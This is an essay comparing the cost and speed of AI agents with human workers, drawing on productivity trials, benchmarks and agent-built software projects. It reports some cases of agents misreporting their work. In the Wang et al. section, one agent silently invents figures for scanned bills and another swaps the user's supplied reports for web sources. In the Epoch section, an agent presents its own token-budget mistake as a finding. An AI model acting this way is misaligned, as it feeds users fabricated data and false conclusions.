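Most researchers who use AI hand over only part of the job. METR sketches a third curve for people assisted by agents. If people choose well when to use the agent, this curve should be above the other two, and assisted people could remain better value than unassisted ones up to budgets much higher than $3,300. But people don't always choose well, and METR cites a 2025 experiment in which AI assistance made people perform worse.

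METR's November pilot gives part of this third curve. It randomly assigned people to work with Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, so it measures only the newer model's advantage over the older one. To measure the advantage over working without AI, METR would need a group with no AI.

### When the curves no longer cross

The expenditure horizon exists only if the agent is better value than people at low budgets and worse value at higher ones. If the agent is better value at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon is undefined.

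The better agents in the speedrun were not close to this. Their speedup grew by roughly the same amount each time spending doubled, while people's speedup doubles when spending doubles, so people always overtake such an agent eventually. Suppose an agent has gained nothing by $100 and gains another 0.3% with each doubling after that. If people gain 1% for every $2,500, they overtake it at about $4,000. If the agent gained 0.6% with each doubling, they would overtake it at about $10,000. Larger gains would delay this further, but to avoid it the agent would have to keep finding improvements at a steady price, as people do.

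The measure would become impractical before that. To find a crossing at $100,000, evaluators have to spend about $100,000 on each run, and they need several runs to know how much the results vary.

Once there is no longer a budget at which people become the better buy, METR proposes describing agents as it describes people, by the cost of a 1% improvement. If an agent kept finding improvements at $1,500 per 1% while people charged $2,500, its cost ratio would be 0.6 at any budget. METR says that if this held for all the kinds of work that go into frontier AI, AI research would count as automated by many definitions.

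## Agents and people timed and priced on the same work

When researchers give agents and people the same tasks, the agents usually finish much sooner and cost much less per attempt. The advantage shrinks once a person has to check the results and redo the bad ones. In OpenAI's GDPval study, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as an expert, but only 1.12 times as fast when the time for checking and redoing was included. Trials of people working with AI are harder to interpret, partly because developers now do other things while their agents run.

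### Freelancers and agents on office tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared 48 freelancers with four agents on 16 tasks, such as checking attendance records and designing a company's landing page. They chose the tasks to cover five skills that 287 computer-using US occupations rely on: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Three freelancers from the marketplace Upwork did each task, and so did ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of OpenHands, an open-source agent.

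On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, or about seven minutes for a job that takes a person an hour. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average. OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, or about 4% and 10% of what the freelancers charged.

But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, and some of their failures were hard to notice. One agent couldn't read the figures in scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble extracting numbers from company reports the user had supplied, and searched the web for other reports instead. People also did more than the instructions required. Two of the three freelancers who designed a landing page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent's version worked only on laptops.

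Suppose an agent that costs $2.39 per task gets half of the tasks right, and a freelancer does the other half for $24.79 each. The average cost is then about $15 per task, or 60% of the human price. If checking each result costs a fifth of the human price, the total rises to about $20. It would still be about $17 if the agent were free.

Wang and colleagues measured wall-clock time, not counting any later checking of the agent's work. They limited the main comparison to tasks that both agents and people completed, because an agent that gives up early can look fast. This restriction made very little difference, since the agents took 88.6% less time when failures were included.

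The selection matters much more for estimating how much labor agents could save overall. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of freelance projects. Claude Fable 5 did work as good as the human's on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out. If all projects were equally long, and an agent saved 88.3% of the time on 15.8% of them and nothing on the rest, it would save 14% of the total time. The work would go 1.16 times as fast overall, compared with 8.5 times as fast on the projects the agent could do. Even this estimate assumes the buyer knows in advance which projects to give the agent.

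The count of completed tasks may also be too high, because Wang and colleagues scored the results with programs, which can accept work that a client would reject. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. Counting only acceptable changes as successes would roughly double the agents' cost per success.

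### How GDPval's advantage shrinks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compares models with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. The public set has 220 tasks, five for each occupation. An average task took an expert 404 minutes, which cost $361 at the occupation's median wage. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast and cost 1/474 as much when OpenAI counted only inference, which works out to about four and a half minutes and $0.76 per task.

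OpenAI then calculated what would happen if an expert reviewed each result and did the task by hand when the result wasn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) · H

GPT-5 took 4.5 minutes to do a task that takes an expert 404 minutes, and reviewing its work took 109 minutes. The work was acceptable 39% of the time, and the expert has to do the task the other 61% of the time. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Having the expert do everything would take only 1.12 times as long and, by the same calculation in dollars, cost 1.18 times as much.

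The review takes 24 times as long as the model's own work, and the expert still has to redo 61% of the tasks. A faster or cheaper model would not shorten the review or reduce the redoing. A model that produced acceptable work more often would reduce the redoing, as shown in the table, which keeps GPT-5's running time and price and changes only the chance that the work is acceptable.

| Chance of acceptable work | Expected time | Times as fast as the expert | Expected cost | Times as cheap |
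|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.1 | $307 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 275 minutes | 1.5 | $231 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 194 minutes | 2.1 | $159 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 | $87 | 4.2 |

If an expert spent 109 minutes reviewing each result, even a model that never failed would make the job less than four times as fast. A company would probably review such a model less carefully, so the largest savings depend on knowing when it is safe to skip the review.

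OpenAI also considered running the model again after each failure until the result was acceptable. With these retries, GPT-5 was 1.39 times as fast as the expert, and the expert cost 1.63 times as much. The calculation assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, but agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

The assumption that the expert starts over is probably too pessimistic, because a flawed draft can still be useful. With GDPval's average times, a draft saves time if the expert can fix it in less than about 290 minutes, or 72% of the time the task takes by hand. But the formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every bad result, so it leaves out any later losses from those the reviewer misses.

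Using AI as the reviewer would be cheaper, but AI reviewers can miss errors too. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, tested AI reviewers on AI drafts with an error rate of 30%. A reviewer told to expect errors in 3% of drafts checked less carefully and missed more errors.

GPT-5's running time and price are also out of date. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on benchmarks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Those tasks differ from GDPval's, but if an agent took that much time and money on a GDPval task and always succeeded, it would be 2.6 times as fast as the expert and 3.2 times as cheap, including review. At GPT-5's speed and price, the figures would be 3.6 and 4.2. Inference would make up almost a quarter of the total cost,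 whereas for GPT-5 it was negligible.

The expert would still spend 109 minutes working in both cases. GDPval's formula adds the model's running time to the expert's working time, so it gives the wall-clock time of a job in which the expert waits for the model. If the expert does other work during the run, a 45-minute run takes no more of their time than a four-minute one.

In October 2026, *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reused GDPval's 220 public tasks to compare AI systems with an expert working alone, and it also recorded an expert using AI. The assisted expert's time includes setting up, prompting, waiting for the AI's output, monitoring, reviewing and correcting. This measures assisted work more directly than GDPval, which relied on an assumption about redoing failed work. Because the total includes waiting, it overstates the attention needed from an expert who could work on another task in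 the meantime.

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of research on agents' costs, points out that switching to a cheaper agent can raise the total cost if people have to redo more of the work. With GDPval's figures, a free model that succeeded 36% of the time would be a worse buy than GPT-5 at $0.76.

### Where the task begins and ends

Some comparisons time people and agents on different amounts of work. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), an agent used readings taken at home to judge how urgently patients needed attention. It took a median of 94.5 seconds per reading, at least three times as long as the 7 to 28 seconds clinicians took. The agent's time included gathering each patient's history, conditions and medications through 21 software tools, while the clinicians were given a summary of this information. In a real clinic, someone would have to read the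 chart first. The agent cost $0.34 per reading, the price of about ten seconds of a person's time at $120 an hour.

*Buildrix* (2026), a test in building engineering, found that agents were much faster than engineers. Agents took nine minutes on average and cost $0.58 per run on eight tasks for which engineers reported 8 to 160 hours of work. The shortest time the engineers reported was 53 times the agents' average. The agents' mean score was 78, compared with 84 for the engineers.

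The 53-fold difference compares the engineers' self-reported working hours with the agents' nine minutes of running time, and neither figure includes checking the agents' results, so it doesn't measure the time saved. The agents also received a structured request, and working out what to ask for can be a large part of an engineering job. Agents matched or beat the engineer on three tasks, but on two of them the engineer had scored only 27 and 56.

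Comparing times across versions of a benchmark can also be misleading. In OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, people succeeded on 72.36% of tasks and took about 112 seconds per task. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and took roughly 40 minutes per task. OSWorld 2.0 has different tasks, so these figures don't establish that Astra is 21 times slower than a person, even though the scores are almost identical.

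An agent's wall-clock time also depends on the computers that run it. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which compares the speed of computer-using agents, therefore gives each agent a second time, calculated as if every model wrote 100 tokens per second. At that rate, the 1,579 tokens that Astra wrote for an average task in the original OSWorld would take about 16 seconds. The programs the agent is using take up the rest of the time.

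### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

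In November, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the employee standard, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

Meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't save 65% of the labor. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or revised every October result if an employee had submitted it. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who only fixed the report's wording would have published a false result. Correcting the report means noticing the mistake, running the experiment again and rewriting the conclusion, which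 could take most of the time the agent had saved.

If none of the drafts is acceptable or even worth fixing, w is zero in GDPval's formula, and using the agent makes the job 28% longer. Epoch's drafts were of some use, so whether the agent saves time depends on how long a person takes to fix them. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgment, and clearly defined work is probably also quicker to fix.

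The saving can also appear suddenly when a model becomes good enough. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Going from 65% to 90% of a task's requirements might save only some of the editing, but meeting all of them could make a human editor unnecessary.

### Developers with and without AI

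About a quarter of the freelancers' workflows that Wang and colleagues recorded, or about a dozen, involved AI tools. Most used AI for individual steps, and about three used it for the whole task. People who used AI for individual steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while people who used it for the whole task were 17.7% slower because they spent so long checking and debugging. These samples are small, and freelancers with less expertise were more likely to use AI for the whole task, which could explain some of the slowdown.

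METR ran a better experiment between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers knew the code well and used tools that are now nearly two years old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

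The follow-up began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
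| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up, because the design left out the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to recruit people for slow work.

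This selection has the opposite effect from counting only tasks that an agent can complete. If a developer submits nine tasks on which AI makes no difference and holds back one on which it saves 18 hours, the trial finds no benefit. Abandoned tasks can have a similar effect. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. If long manual tasks are missing from the data, working by hand looks faster than it is.

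METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. That seems likely, but the support for it comes more from METR's interviews and its reasoning about selection than from the measured times.

Developers recorded how long they spent on each task, which should include only the time they were paying attention to it. Agents have made that harder to record, because some developers work on an unrelated task while the agent runs. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, does something else for an hour, and then spends 20 minutes checking the result. The task takes 30 minutes of attention but 90 minutes of wall-clock time, so AI appears to either halve the time or increase it by half, depending on which number the developer records.

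### Time saved and value gained

Saving time is worth less if the results get worse. *Counting the Bandages* reanalyzes an experiment in which consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those given GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time.

AI saved 11.5 minutes per task and added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred tasks. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives 47 minutes, so AI was worth using only if finding and correcting each wrong answer took less than 47 minutes of a consultant's time. Doing the whole task by hand took less time than that, but a wrong answer that reaches a client could easily cost more than 47 minutes of a consultant's time is worth. GPT-4 is an old model, and the researchers deliberately picked a task that it did badly. The same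 calculation would work for a current agent, using its own times and error rates.

AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. A developer might spend one hour with an agent building a dashboard that would take eight hours by hand. If the dashboard is worth only two hours of work, the developer would not have built it without AI, so the gain is worth one hour of work, not the seven-hour difference in building time.

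METR (2026) asked technical workers separately about their speed and the value of their work. The median reported increase in value among 349 workers was between 1.4-fold and twofold, although METR lists reasons to doubt that the increase was so large. Its first trial had shown that developers' estimates of their own speed can be quite unreliable.

Counting output has similar problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that this plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but far less than eightfold.

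### The November pilot

METR's November 2026 pilot avoided some of these problems by giving everyone the same script to speed up. Participants couldn't hold back the tasks on which AI would help most, as developers had in the earlier trial. The pilot also didn't need to select jointly completed tasks, because it compared how long two groups took to reach the same level of performance. The group using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours and the group using Opus 4.6 took eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. At $120 an hour, the 3.6 hours of human attention saved are worth $432, so Fable 5 would be the more economical choice for this job if it cost less than $432 extra to run.

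The exact speedup depends on when people with Opus 4.6 made their gains. If they had made them all by the sixth hour and then got stuck, the fair comparison would be six hours against 4.4, a speedup of about 1.4-fold. One optimization task is also a narrow basis for conclusions about research in general, especially one with a score that agents can check themselves. The difference between the models might be smaller for designing an experiment or interpreting an ambiguous result.

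Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes a November paper by Yining Hua of Harvard that found almost no benefit from a newer model in developers' everyday work. A US export-control order made Fable 5 unavailable from June 12 to July 1, 2026, and developers who had been using it in Claude Code went back mostly to Opus 4.8. Their rate of merged changes hardly fell. Adopting a coding agent had made a much larger difference than the choice of model.

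The two results may both be right. Opus 4.8 is newer than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot, so Hua's developers probably lost less when they switched. The studies also measured different outcomes, and the number of merged changes is a poor measure of how many hours each one took or how much it improved the software. A developer who finishes a change in four hours instead of eight may still have to wait until the next day for a colleague to review it.

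## What large agent projects have cost and how long they took

Some companies have given agents projects much longer than the tasks in those trials. In three software projects from 2026, agents produced hundreds of thousands of lines of code within weeks or months, apparently for much less than a team's wages. But no human team did the same work for comparison, and OpenAI's figures for its researchers' everyday tasks are much less impressive.

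### Three software projects

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler can build the Linux operating system, although it uses an existing compiler for one part. The code it produces is less efficient than code from GCC, the standard free compiler, even with GCC's optimizations switched off.

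In the other two projects, agents replaced existing programs. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude moved Bun, the JavaScript tool he created, from the programming language Zig to Rust. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026) in the newsletter Engineer's Codex.

| Project | Size | Agent bill | Wall-clock time | People | Human alternative |
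|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 100,000 lines | Just under $20,000 | Two weeks | One researcher | Much more than the bill (Carlini) |
| Bun | 535,000 lines of Zig | – | 11 days | One engineer | 8 to 16 months for a team (scaled from GitHub's) |
| GitHub's agent software | Over 800,000 lines of Rust | About $120,000 | About 3.5 months | One engineer, backed by a team | One to two years for a team (the engineer) |

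The estimates in the last column are all rough. Carlini wrote only that the bill was a fraction of what it would have cost him, let alone a team, to do the work. For GitHub's rewrite, the engineer who did most of it estimated how long a team would once have needed. The figure for Bun is that estimate scaled down by lines of code, which are a poor measure of effort, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

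The $20,000 spent on the compiler would pay an engineer for 167 hours at $120 an hour, or about four weeks. Cotra thinks projects of this kind would take a person many weeks or months. If a person would have needed six months, or about 1,000 hours, to write the compiler, the agents cost a sixth as much as the person would have. If a person would have needed six weeks, the agents cost about two-thirds as much. Neither estimate counts Carlini's own time.

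For GitHub, the result depends on team size. Five engineers would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million over one to two years, so the $120,000 bill is 5% to 10% of the cost of that team. But the engineer who led the rewrite also spent three and a half months on it, which adds about $70,000 at the same wage and raises the ratio to 8% to 16%. Counting the colleagues who backed the project would raise it further. The saving is probably still large, unless the estimate of one to two years is far too long.

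### Why these projects suited agents

All three projects had something to test the new code against. When agents rewrite a program, they can test the new version's behavior against the old one's. Without such tests, 11 days would have been far too short for the Bun project. One engineer could not have checked the code mainly by reading it, because reading 535,000 lines at one line a second takes 149 hours, or more than 13 hours a day for 11 days.

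The work could also be split up while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could fix a different one. This stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which is effectively a single test. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the result failed, the problem lay in the files the new compiler had handled, and agents could work on different bugs again.

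Cotra argues that human work gets easier to divide as projects get longer. Debugging one failing test is hard to share, but different people can build parts of a month-long project at the same time. Many projects that occupy several people for months might therefore be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. One of her colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, rather than one person. The compiler and the two rewrites would be much shorter tasks by that measure than by total hours.

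She doubts that this would work for every project, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole could itself be a two-month task. In the three software projects, the people who wrote the existing programs and tests had already done much of this work, and the human estimates don't include the cost of creating those programs and tests.

### What the three cases can't tell us

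No human team did the same work for comparison, so we don't know whether one would have taken one year or three. A team might also have chosen a smaller project. If a company would never have paid $1.2 million for a rewrite, it doesn't save that amount by having agents do it for less.

Failed projects are also less likely to be published, and all three projects took place at companies that sell coding agents (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025). With a five-person team, a project like GitHub's could fail about five times for every success before agents cost as much as the low estimate for people. That margin is comfortable if the $190,000 for the agents and the lead engineer was nearly the whole cost, but it shrinks quickly if a whole team had to help.

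An account written soon after a project ends also leaves out later repairs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematical results on October 6, 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error, and it revised 14 others. Early accounts of software projects can also omit repairs if tests miss a bug that users later find.

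### Waiting for experiments and checking results

Faster agents don't help much when a project has to wait for computers. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent design an image-recognition model over about ten weeks. The agent submitted around 150 training jobs to a shared cluster, and the jobs used about 2,400 GPU-hours in total. The typical job took two and a half hours, and the longest took six days.

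The agent had to wait for each result before starting the next experiment, and faster thinking would not have removed that wait. A person running the same experiments in the same order would also have waited, so the agent mainly saved human attention. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the experiments cost $6,000, equivalent to 50 hours of pay at $120 an hour. The agent used few tokens while waiting because it stopped after submitting each job and resumed when the results were ready. The researchers had to tell it to do this, since it had been checking the queue itself.

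They could have finished sooner by running several experiments at once, but they ran one at a time so that the agent could tell which change had caused each result. A single early idea produced about 80% of the accuracy gain on one small image test, so most of the later experiments improved accuracy very little, at least on that test.

The project also needed some human work, though less than ordinary research. Safdar and Saadeldin list nine interventions, including the original brief and the decision to stop. They told the agent to look for structural changes instead of adjusting settings, and later gave it five example directions. The agent used versions of all five, so some of the important ideas came from people.

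Agents can also run on a company's own hardware, where the company pays for electricity instead of tokens. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) ran agents this way to design and study electrical equipment in simulation, and measured the power, energy, tokens and time each run used.

The electricity for a run can cost far less than checking the result. Suppose, using invented prices, that electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour and ten minutes of an engineer's time costs $20. A device that draws 200 watts for 40 minutes uses about two cents of electricity, so a ten-minute check costs a thousand times as much. If nine runs fail for each success, the electricity for all ten costs 20 cents, and checking them by hand costs $200.

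Simulation can reduce the checking, because a program can test a design under conditions the agent didn't see, but someone still has to decide which conditions matter and write the test. The researchers point out that a slow run also ties up the device, the simulation software license and sometimes an engineer waiting for the answer. A failed run ties them up just as much as a successful one.

### How long a task agents can do inside OpenAI and Google

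Large projects that companies choose to publicize are a poor guide to ordinary work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) covers the tasks that OpenAI researchers gave to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. Success rates had generally risen since January, but in the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

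In November OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, with an updated method. Its success rates count only work done without human help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The table adds horizons calculated by fitting METR's curve to each month's two success rates, with each range of task lengths represented by the geometric mean of its endpoints (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

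| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The fitted curves suggest that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months while the 80% horizon hardly grew. These estimates are rough, especially at 80%, because they extend the curves to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Better models may also not explain all of the improvement, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, as OpenAI warns. If they learned to avoid hopeless tasks, success rates would rise without any change in the agents.

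Agents' success depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

OpenAI also said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 50% horizon of about two hours, because on the fitted October curve agents would still complete about one in six tasks that take a person three working days.

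Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report for one of its models, concludes that AI isn't significantly accelerating AI research and development from end to end. It finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved. Ramez Naam used Google's data to calculate a time horizon that can be compared with OpenAI's.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. His charts imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, although Faisal's account of his analysis gives 16 minutes for OpenAI. Naam's benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

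Naam converted these benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR hadn't measured them directly. They are roughly six to nine hours, which is plausible. METR's best 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and its 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter, which would put its best 80% horizon at about seven to ten hours.

Naam also estimates that the best model on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. The ratio of 33 is more convincing, because 26.7 hours is about three or four times what METR's results suggest. The larger ratio also compares the best model available with whatever mixture of models employees were using.

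The gap also depends on the success rate. At 50%, METR's 40-hour horizon is about 18 times the roughly two-hour horizon fitted to OpenAI's October figures. Naam's claim that the gap is growing quickly is weaker at this success rate, because OpenAI's fitted horizon doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months for METR's.

Naam thinks the gap exists because real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues also found that models did badly on work a computer can't check. But the people used for comparison also differ. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same issues. If OpenAI's task lengths describe researchers who know the code, a task that takes a METR contractor 40 hours could take one of them only two to eight.

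That could explain much of the gap and, at the extreme, all of the gap at 50%. It probably explains less, because many of METR's tasks don't depend on knowing an existing project. Naam also lists the possible objection that some tasks at work are impossible. If a researcher asks an agent to make a bad method work, a person would have failed too. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths, but it doesn't give agents tasks that nobody could do.

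### What a shorter horizon does to the cost ratio

If agents fail more often at real work than on benchmarks, a company has to pay people to do more of the tasks. Successful runs on METR's tasks used tokens worth about 3% of the human labor. GDPval's formula adds the cost of reviewing every result and redoing the failures by hand. If a review takes a fifth of the time the task takes by hand, the total cost as a share of human cost is:

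0.03 + 0.20 + (1 − p)

| Work | Chance of success | Total cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|
| Six-hour tasks, on METR's curve with a 40-hour horizon | 83% | 40% |
| OpenAI, monitoring training runs | 79% | 44% |
| OpenAI, tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 77% |
| OpenAI, tasks of four to eight hours | 35% | 88% |
| OpenAI, code for running and serving models | 25% | 98% |

On the benchmark, the agent saves 60% of the cost of a six-hour task. With OpenAI's success rate for tasks of four to eight hours, it saves only 12%. Free tokens would raise that to 15%, so cheaper inference would make little difference. A company that knows its own success rate and checking time can use them in the formula without knowing the agent's time horizon.

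Researchers can reduce the cost by helping an agent instead of starting again. Suppose that interventions double the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 35% to 70%, which is roughly what OpenAI's September report implies. If rescuing a task takes a tenth of the time needed to do it by hand, the total cost falls from 88% of human cost to about 57%. The rescued tasks would count as failures on a benchmark that allows no help.

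If real tasks differ from the benchmark only because people who know the code finish them faster, the cost ratio still rises. The agent succeeds as often as on the benchmark, but each success replaces fewer hours of paid work. Tokens then make up a larger share of the cost, so cheaper inference would lower the ratio considerably.

OpenAI's spending suggests that agents in real use cost much more than 3% of what human labor does. In mid-August, the median researcher used just over $600 of tokens a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October the median had reached $2,400, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. If agents cost 3% of a human wage of $120 an hour, $2,400 a day would buy each researcher work that takes a human 667 hours, or 83 working days, and nobody at OpenAI reports getting close to that much.

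The Rundown AI reports that agents run for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If a tenth of researchers spend at least $23,000 a day and the next 40% at least $2,400, average spending is at least $3,260 a day, or about $71 for each hour that an agent runs. At a human wage of $120 an hour, an agent would have to do 36 minutes of useful human work per hour to be worth that. Agents spend some of their time on failed attempts, and several may be working on the same problem.

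OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or four people on a team of ten. If the remaining six each used $2,400 of tokens a day, the tokens would cost $14,400 a day. The trade would be worth the money only if each of the four people given up would have cost at least $3,600 a day, or $900,000 over a year of 250 working days.

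At $120 an hour, those four people would cost $3,840 a day, so the agents would cost 3.75 times as much as the labor they replaced. This comparison relies on a hypothetical survey answer, and OpenAI probably pays much less than its customers to run its own models. Leading AI researchers can also cost far more than $120 an hour, and those who don't pay for their own tokens have little reason to save them. OpenAI could get a good return from agents at these prices, but a company paying ordinary wages might lose money using them the same way.

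## How falling prices and limited chips move the point of parity

At list prices, the agents that OpenAI's researchers run may cost more than the people they would replace. Using agents for the same work could be good value within a year, because AI of a given ability gets cheaper quickly. But the newest models don't follow that trend, and there may not be enough chips to run agents on all the work where they would save money.

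### The newest model, a fixed standard and a finished task

The "price of AI" can mean the price per token of the newest model, the price of a fixed level of performance, or the cost of a finished task. In 2026 these often moved in opposite directions.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, double the price of its Opus model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Fable 5.1, released in September, kept those prices but cut the charge for cached input (text the provider has already processed and stored) by 75%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 still cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 at its highest effort setting, because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. One setting lower, it scored higher than Fable 5 and cost 13% less, so the release made work of the old standard cheaper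 even though the best available work became more expensive.

| Model and effort setting | Score on the Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 51 | $0.18 |
| Fable 5.1, low | 58 | $0.77 |
| Fable 5, maximum | 62 | $3.14 |
| Opus 5, maximum | 63 | $2.34 |
| Fable 5.1, second highest | 65 | $2.72 |
| Fable 5.1, maximum | 66 | $3.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 66 | About $1.50 |

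OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Astra and Fable 5.1 have the same list prices for input and output, and Astra's cached input is more expensive, so the whole difference in cost per task comes from the number and mix of tokens they use.

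These costs are per attempt, not per success. The index also mixes exam questions with agent work. Artificial Analysis later rescaled it, which lowered the scores of Fable 5.1 and Astra from 66 to 53 although the models had not changed.

Over longer periods, the price of a given level of performance has fallen sharply. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

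Other methods give much slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted token prices for the ability of all the models on sale and found that the adjusted price fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The average list price rose about 7% a year, so the whole decline came from better models. From January to July 2026, the adjusted price didn't fall. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models but had almost no trend for flagship models.

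Most of the gap between 13-fold and 40% comes from what each study measured. Roodman and Bye always switched to the cheapest model and setting that was good enough, while Zhu averaged prices across the market and measured them per token rather than per answer. A company that switches as freely should see a fall closer to 13-fold, at least on work that resembles the benchmarks. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

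### From possible to affordable

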